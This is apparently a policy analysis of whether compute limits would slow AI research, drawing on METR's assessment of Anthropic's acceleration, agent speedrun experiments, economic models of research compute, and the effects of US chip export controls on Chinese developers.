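In July, METR let six AI systems work on the speedrun from a record set in March and compared their spending with that of human contributors, who need very roughly $2,500 of labour for a 1% improvement. For each agent, it estimated the largest budget at which the agent would make more progress than a human with the same money. After more than $10,000 of spending, these estimates ranged from nothing to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest but genuine improvements. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but this share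 suggests that AI researchers can use a great deal of compute even when each experiment is cheap.

Newer systems do better. On a version of the contest that counts training steps, the AI company Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in about nine days, and that Opus 5 closed 54% in three days.

### Extrapolating from small runs

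Proving an idea would take much less compute if AI researchers could extrapolate from small runs, as Davidson expects. Gundlach's study partly supports him. Its final experiments ran for three days on eight older Nvidia chips, using at most about a seventh of GPT-2's compute. That was enough to show that the transformer's error falls faster with scale than the LSTM's. The wide range around the study's estimate matters less here, because a company choosing between two designs needs to know which one improves faster, and can learn the exact size of the advantage later.

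But the team knew in advance which design had won. To compare a hundred unfamiliar ideas fairly, a company would have to tune each one properly at several sizes and measure its slope. Gundlach's team acknowledge that more careful tuning of the LSTM might have narrowed the gap they found.

The 2020 advice on model size and data shows how extrapolation can fail. It was based on experiments with small models, which gave the wrong slopes, and other developers may have followed it until the Chinchilla study. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small scale but also to two avoidable choices, leaving some parameters out of the count and using a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training. More careful researchers might have got the right answer from the same small experiments. Davidson expects this kind of improvement from AI researchers, though it took the larger Chinchilla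 study to reveal the error.

Some methods, such as training a model to reason at length, give no useful signal at small scale, however carefully researchers analyse the results. That training rewards a model's successes, so a model too weak to solve any problems has nothing to learn from. Other methods give misleading results at small scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but did harm once there was enough compute to learn from all the data.

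Josephson accepts that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but says the experiments that leading companies call small now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. He thinks these medium-sized runs are large enough to show which ideas will benefit from scale. If he is right, companies rarely need near-frontier experiments, but a cap of eight H100s would still hurt them.

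### The trials nobody published

Papers report what worked, so Barnett's estimates leave out failed attempts. He calls them a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but researchers could have needed less than he estimates, since some of that compute was probably wasted.

We can test how much this matters by supposing that failures multiplied the operations behind every innovation by 10 or by 100, and applying the caps again. The nine innovations with negligible operations stay negligible:

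| Operations multiplied by | Left by the GPT-2 cap | Left by both caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | 21 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| 10 | 15 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| 100 | 12 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

Even with the largest correction, twelve of the innovations, a third of the total, stay under the cap on operations, but nine of those are the ones that took almost no operations before correction. The transformer stays under the cap with a tenfold correction but exceeds it with a hundredfold one. So Barnett's conclusion holds up well for software engineering but much less well for new model designs.

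Nobody has measured the true correction, and it probably varies a lot between fields. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two leading speedrun contributors told METR in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

AI agents doing research may produce many more failed experiments than people do, because they can try far more ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and cut the best result from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement. Even at a third of the chips' maximum speed, that is more than 10^22 operations, several times the compute used to train GPT-2. The agents used the equivalent of about 42 chips running around the clock. With eight chips,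 the same search would have taken ten weeks.

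## What has been observed inside AI companies

Research on the largest models, unlike the small, public speedrun, happens inside a few companies that keep most details of their chip use private. Outsiders rely on estimates, what the companies choose to disclose and, since November 2026, an outside evaluator's eleven-week study of one company.

### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, when humans were still doing nearly all the research. Epoch separately put the share of OpenAI's chips running models at 44%. If that share also held in 2024, about half of OpenAI's chips went to experiments and about 6% to final training runs. A threshold on training compute is designed to catch only the final training runs.

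Running AI systems that do research has since become a distinct use of compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%, but the growth rate doesn't show where it ended. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%, and the difference matters a great deal to a regulator deciding which use of chips to limit.

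Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal research platform. Inference for these agents may need few chips. At Epoch AI's central estimate of about 15 digital workers per H100, 30,000 would occupy about 2,000 chips, with an interval from about 50 to 35,000 chips. Agents that work around the clock or think at great length would need more chips than this conversion implies.

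The agents' experiments could need far more compute. The two agents that Prime Intellect set to work on the speedrun each used about 21 chips around the clock. If all 30,000 of Anthropic's agents used chips at that rate, they would need about 630,000, roughly as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had for all its research and training. Most of the agents probably use fewer, since much of their work must be writing code and reading results. But outsiders can infer very little about compute from the number of agents unless the company also discloses how many experiments they run.

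According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, an outside organization, had planned to examine how Anthropic splits its compute between improving its models' capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The rest of the study went ahead, and METR published it on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for analysing data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, headcount,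 the amount of code written across the company and in some research teams, and the company's spending over time on running AI agents.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

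The published evidence for the doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models contributed to the result, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Without the newest models, the speed-up looked smaller. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

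Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, so it understates the real uncertainty. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

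METR repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. But METR also thought it might be underestimating the speed-up if some growth rates had risen again in recent months.

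### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It said this estimate was substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The evidence on individual productivity is plentiful but hard to use. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup in one person's work is not the same as a speedup for the whole company. METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, in a review that found the company's February report on the risks of automated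 research did not adequately support its conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, including what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

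Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. They also described signs that this might change soon. The doubling therefore comes from a company where people still directed the research with help from powerful AI, an earlier stage than the full automation in most of the economic models.

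### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, the evidence most relevant to the role of chips. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

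Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but the same argument would justify withholding nearly any information that a regulator needs to judge whether limits on compute would work. A government could ask for the information in confidence.

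An earlier episode shows how much a company's choice of what to publish can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

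One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What METR ruled out

The most important point in the assessment for compute governance is that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Some press coverage broadened this claim. The Indian Express summarised it under the words "More compute is not the driver", and Infobae used a heading with much the same meaning.

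METR's statement is narrower than that in two ways. First, it is about a change in the growth rate, so training compute could have kept growing as fast as before and supplied a large part of the progress. Second, it covers only training compute, which METR distinguishes from experiment compute by listing both when it discusses possible bottlenecks. A company could therefore have doubled the number of chips its researchers use for trial runs, or used ten times as many chips to run AI agents, without contradicting the finding.

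METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents over time, but the published version gives no figure for it. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months from "limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute, or data". It had low confidence in this view because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

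METR found no bottleneck when it assessed Anthropic with the chips the company had and expected to buy. This doesn't show that research no longer needs many chips, because a company that needs a great many would also have no bottleneck if it expected to get them. Nor does the finding predict what would happen if a government took some of the chips away.

The 80% that METR attributes to AI also depends partly on chips, because the AI assistants themselves run on them.

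### The compute that might have grown

Karthik Tadepalli argues that the missing factor is probably large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive. They now produce twice as many ideas worth testing, which makes each extra chip more useful, so the company has a reason to add chips until the next one is no longer worth its price. If the price per chip stays the same as the company buys more, and extra progress stays equally valuable, it reaches that point when its research compute has also doubled. Progress then doubles too. Given the exponents, 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, comes from more productive labour and 45% from more compute.

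Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. This reduces AI's own share to 44%, with 36% due to extra research compute and the remaining 20% still due to other causes. He concludes that the result favours regulations that restrict research compute.

The interviews offer some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Another said that people could try ten ideas and see which ones worked. Brinsa reports a similar account from a researcher whose colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. If AI removes that delay, people run more experiments, which require more chips unless each experiment gets smaller.

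But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no data on it. The growth doesn't follow from his formula either. The formula holds each input's share of spending constant, so a company with a fixed research budget would spend the same amount on chips after its researchers became twice as productive. Research compute grows only if the company decides that faster progress is worth a bigger budget, which is plausible for a company in a race but still an assumption.

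The cost of extra chips matters too. A company short of chips has to take them from training or paying customers, and each additional chip costs more than the last. According to Barlark, AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. The formula then implies that a company whose researchers became twice as productive would add only about 23% more compute. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic responded so weakly over a whole year, since he expects leading companies to review their compute allocation every month.

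The same formula gives how productive the researchers must have become if research compute grew no faster than before. This depends on how much of the earlier progress came from training compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to growing compute. If that half continued at its old pace, as METR's finding suggests, the speed of software progress would have had to triple for the speed of total progress to double.

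| Required speed-up of software progress | Gain in labour, research compute on its old trend | Gain in labour, if research compute grows in step |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (all earlier progress came from software) | 3.5× | 2×, with 2× the compute |
| 3× (half came from training compute) | 7.4× | 3×, with 3× the compute |

All the gains are relative to the old trend. Without extra research compute, researchers would need to be between 3.5 and 7.4 times as productive, which is more than Kwa's lower limit of 2 but less than the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. With extra compute, they would need to be only two to three times as productive. This makes Tadepalli's explanation attractive to anyone who distrusts the polls, but doesn't confirm it, because hiring also adds to labour and the 0.55 is only an estimate.

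### Two meanings of "due to AI"

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI the company would have had neither the ideas nor the extra chips, so it makes sense to credit AI with the effects of both. If a government had instead capped the company's chips, the researchers could not have tested all the new ideas, and the gain would have been smaller.

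The second comparison is the relevant one for control over chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute without changing labour would slow software progress by about 27%, and by more if the cut also left fewer chips for running the AI assistants.

### A weak loop and rising spending

Some sceptics doubt that AI's contribution can grow into an explosion. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. If a loop that is just strong enough has a strength of 1, his claim puts the present one at 0.1 to 0.2. At a strength of 0.2, an outside change that makes progress 1% faster leads to better AI, which adds another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. The loop amplifies the progress that people and money produce, multiplying its pace by 1/(1 − strength), so a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would make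 progress only 11–25% faster in the long run.

METR's figures can be turned around in the same way, by asking what strength would produce the speed-up it attributes to AI:

| Overall pace | Share of the speed-up due to AI | Pace with AI's share only | Implied strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 80% (METR) | 1.24× | 0.19 |
| 2× | 44% (Tadepalli) | 1.44× | 0.31 |
| 2× | 80% (METR) | 1.8× | 0.44 |
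| 3× | 80% (METR) | 2.6× | 0.62 |

Naam's range fits the lowest speed-up that METR considers plausible, while METR's central figures imply a loop two to four times as strong as he thinks. The calculation can only produce values below 1, because it assumes that the pace has settled at a new level, whereas a loop strong enough to sustain itself would keep raising the pace. A year of data is too short to tell whether the pace has settled or is still rising, especially when the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

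Another objection, which Dean Ball of OpenAI has relayed, is that spending on compute is growing even faster. If companies have to buy ever more chips to go twice as fast, the speed-up seems to come more from spending than from machines improving themselves. Rising revenue pays for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

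However, fast growth in compute spending can't by itself explain why progress sped up. Compute was already growing much faster than capability when progress was steady, because ideas get harder to find, so spending growth would also have had to speed up. Todd's combined figures do show this, but partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year for some time, became a larger part of the total. If Anthropic's research compute had followed its revenue, it would have grown at a similar rate before and after October 2025, and would explain little of the change.

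Anthropic's research compute may not have followed its revenue. A company can move chips from serving customers to research, or raise money from investors and buy more. The spending objection and Tadepalli's argument both depend on how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after the acceleration began, and only Anthropic has those figures.

The sceptics' case is encouraging for a government that wants to use chips to slow AI research, because limits on compute can slow a weak loop that needs constant purchases of compute. But if METR's central estimate is right and research compute stayed on its old trend, AI assistants already get much more out of each chip, and a given limit will allow faster progress than it would have two years ago.

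### One company with no comparison

METR confidently ruled out larger training runs as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress because it could establish roughly when the speedup began and compare that date with the company's record of training runs. It remained unsure about nearly every other explanation, since causes that grew over the same months are much harder to separate. During that time, AI assistance improved, the company hired people, its spending on agents changed, and new models arrived.

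Some of Anthropic's speed-up may also have started elsewhere, since its researchers read papers and see what competitors release. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic benefits unusually strongly from its own models. If so, its speed-up would be a poor guide to companies that use AI less or have fewer chips to run it on. METR couldn't test this because it studied only one company.

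It also includes no case of a company losing compute while keeping the same people and models, which would be the most direct evidence of leverage. Smaller losses may happen often, because when a company moves chips into a large training run, some of its research teams may have to wait weeks for experiments. Anthropic's records of agent spending, code and progress by team could show whether those teams slow down in proportion to the compute they lose, switch to trials that need less compute, or hardly notice. Unlike a year of rising benchmark scores, this comparison would measure the effect of taking compute away, but it would need care because the teams that lose chips are probably the ones whose work managers value least.

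## What Chinese developers' shortage of chips shows

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls come close to the missing comparison, in which capable researchers keep their skills but have fewer chips. They create a natural experiment, meaning a change made for other reasons that happens to vary what a researcher wants to study. The experiment is imperfect because the two countries' companies differ in more than chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

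### The size of the shortage

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates the gap between US and Chinese compute. It divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad, and projects this ratio under two US policies. Strict enforcement, which would stop smuggling and unlicensed rental and end licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. A transactional policy would let Chinese firms rent American compute from US cloud companies.

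| US policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7 | 5 |
| Transactional | Grows fast | 7 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | Grows slowly | 12 | 17 |
| Strict enforcement | Grows fast | 12 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely.

Other counts put the ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2026 between roughly 6.5 and 12. In October, a co-host of ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast on technology policy, put the US total at more than 30 million H100 equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Those two totals give a ratio of about 6.5. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put the ratio between 9 and 12.

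China's total compute is uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up imported, smuggled, domestically made and rented chips and got about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. A companion ChinaTalk estimate reached the same figure from the work the chips do. It assumed that only a fifth of the chips are in use at any moment, and assuming a tenth would have doubled the total.

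National totals are also a poor measure of research compute, because most of these chips serve customers or belong to firms that don't develop leading models. The companion estimate allocates at least 128,000 H100 equivalents to all model training and research in China. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, OpenAI alone had about 620,000 for those purposes. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

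### How far behind the models are

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that time, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The gap looks smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The true gap may be larger still, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their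 best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only skill at cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the results. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

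Later cyber results were less favourable to the open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their lag at six to seven months. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

### The lag that fewer chips should cause

Frontier AI advances so fast that even a large shortage of chips should cause only a short delay, provided that both sides have the same methods. A lag of a few months therefore doesn't show that compute hardly matters.

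Suppose a Chinese developer always uses the leaders' latest methods and trains with a sixteenth of their compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The developer then reaches any given level about a year after they do. In general, the lag in months is 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute):

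| Leaders' advantage in training compute | Lag if methods improve 3× a year | Lag if methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 8 months | 5.5 months |
| 10× | 10 months | 7 months |
| 16× | 12 months | 8.5 months |

The Institute for Progress did a similar calculation using the Epoch index. It found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead was about 6.5 months (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

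So the observed lag is roughly what we would expect from a sixfold to tenfold shortage, and somewhat shorter than we would expect from a 16-fold one. This leaves the question of how Chinese developers have had methods nearly as good as the leaders'. If they had to discover everything themselves with a tenth of the compute, and progress was proportional to the square root of compute, as Greenblatt assumes, their methods would improve only about a third as fast. They would then fall another three to five months behind every year, but the lag has not grown steadily like this since 2023.

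There are three possible explanations. Research may need little compute, following others' discoveries may take less compute than making them, or the chip shortage may never have been severe.

### What the developers say

Chinese developers generally say they are short of compute. By April 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu had said the gap with American AI might be "actually widening", according to Epoch AI. After the US moved in November to restrict rented compute, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive told investors that the company might lower its long-term target for data centres, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026).

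The shortage also affects services. NDTV reports that after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot announced separate memberships for coding and general use, partly to manage its computing resources.

The most specific testimony comes from a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, cited by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. This person said that if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. It is hard to judge how much leverage this implies without knowing what share of Moonshot's chips are abroad. The estimate also combines delays to research with delays to training runs.

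Executives whose model is late or whose spending forecast has fallen have a reason to blame US export controls, so their companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if they could simply copy finished methods.

### Getting by with less

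Some Chinese results suggest that good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In the data behind Epoch AI's comparison, DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, scores 133 on the capabilities index, and its V3.2, from a year later, scores 146. Estimated training compute rose only 27% between them, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Over the same year, the best American models improved by about 11 points, while their compute grew much faster.

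Most of DeepSeek's gain came early. By May 2025 its R1 model had reached 142, after DeepSeek added training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI had already shown to work. Over the next six months, DeepSeek gained four points and the best American score rose by six, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek therefore progressed rapidly on nearly constant training compute, but much of that progress may have come from a discovery made elsewhere, and DeepSeek's experiment compute may also have grown.

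A shortage also gives companies a reason to use compute more efficiently. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with methods that save compute, and suggests that companies with small training runs can take risks on unproven ideas. According to AISI, one of the long cyberattack tests costs about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though prices may not reflect costs and V4-Pro did not get as far.

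Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200 chips for 2026, according to Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. The orders suggest that these companies need chips, but don't show on their own that research needs many, because companies would want many to serve customers even if research needed few. The record of major discoveries is better evidence. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute, though they also have some of the best-paid researchers.

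### Following the leaders

A developer that is behind its rivals can save compute by reading published work, hiring people who know what one of them did, or learning that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

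Companies with more compute also get ideas from those with less, especially since many Chinese developers publish their models. If both sides copy each other equally well, the one with ten times the compute keeps its full advantage, so Epoch AI doubts that shared methods alone could offset a tenfold gap.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it benefits from training that someone else paid for. This may take little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's ability to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but by less than tenfold.

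The Institute for Progress attributes about half of the expected 13-month gap to distillation. If the lag varies with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving it is equivalent to having four times the compute, which fits Epoch AI's guess. This agreement is weaker evidence if the institute attributed to distillation everything that compute did not explain. Some Chinese developers also dispute the role of distillation. Lin reports that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible.

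If Chinese developers lag only slightly because they can copy the leaders, their experience is weak evidence of how limiting compute would affect the leaders themselves. A company at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to copy, so losing chips could slow it far more than a similar shortage has slowed its followers.

### Chips that got through

Chinese developers may also have kept up because they got many of the chips that the controls were meant to deny them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, or roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

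Smuggling also added to Chinese developers' supply of chips. According to an analysis that ChinaTalk cites, four Chinese companies have released six leading models that show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or smuggled. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under criminal investigation in the US, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

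The Institute for Progress estimated that with a complete export ban and no smuggling, the United States would have gained 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. This estimate counts only new chips, so it isn't directly comparable with Rhodium Group's ratio, but it suggests that China's shortage was much milder than such a ban would have caused.

The leaks didn't end the shortage. Rhodium Group's ratio already includes rented compute, and several companies together had only as much as Anthropic used alone. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites people in the industry who said that clusters of smuggled chips inside China were far from enough for training.

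On balance, the best explanation for Chinese developers' record is that their chip shortage is real but moderate, and that following the leading developers takes less compute than being first. The idea that research needs little compute explains the record less well, because it doesn't account for the companies' heavy spending on experiments. But nobody has separated the effects of distillation from those of chips obtained despite export controls.

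### What would tell the explanations apart

Two changes in late 2026 may help. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the compute that foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies, and American developers have been making their models' outputs harder to copy. Each explanation predicts a different response:

| Main reason for the short lag | If Chinese developers lose rented chips | If they can no longer copy outputs |
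|---|---|---|
| Research needs little compute | Little change | Little change |
| Distillation is cheap | Smaller change | Lag grows soon |
| Chips leaked through | Lag grows, most where companies rented most | Little change |

The timing of the effects should also differ. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that curbs on distillation would first affect the later stages of training, and therefore updates to existing models, while the loss of rented compute would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Companies also differ in how exposed they are to that loss. According to Lin, the consultant Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres. DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips. If Moonshot falls further behind while DeepSeek doesn't, that would suggest the loss of rented chips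 is the cause.

The two changes came close together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November but is late, and one source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it into 2027. A model due that month should have finished most of its training before the rule took effect, so something else probably contributed to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but attributes this to both sets of curbs.

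Even a clear change in the lag would not show how much of the lost compute had gone to experiments. Researchers would also need to see whether Chinese companies ran fewer trials and came up with fewer new methods. Fewer new methods would be evidence that a lack of experiments holds back research, whereas late models with equally good new methods would suggest that the companies mainly lacked chips for full training runs.

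The past record also comes from research led mostly by humans. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to increasingly pull ahead by running more AI systems as researchers, even if the compute ratio stays the same. So a short lag in 2026 doesn't rule out much greater leverage from compute once AI systems do most of the research.

### The self-reliance objection

The best-known objection to the controls is that they help China build a competing chip industry, when selling it chips would keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the most prominent person making this objection. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that in April 2026 he argued that China already had enough compute and could combine many weaker chips because it had plenty of cheap energy. The objection matters for compute governance because the US government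 has much less control over chips that China designs and makes itself.

Castro (2026) adds in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Chinese companies can't build long-term businesses on chips that the next change in US rules might take away. Protected from foreign competition, Huawei has increased production and improved its chips, and Chinese developers increasingly design their software for Huawei's chips. Recent spending plans support this. According to Freedom Bunker, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia products in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on their own chips.

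China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, years before the US export controls, as Asia Society points out. When the US began allowing H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The Chinese government apparently wants a domestic industry whether or not the US sells it chips. The controls probably matter more for private companies, many of which preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them.

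Demand for domestic chips also doesn't guarantee their supply. Under very generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but that its computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2% because Nvidia's output grows faster. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4% in 2026 and attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only about a quarter of the 7-nanometre chips from SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. These limits on supply make it hard for China to follow Huang's suggestion of using more chips.

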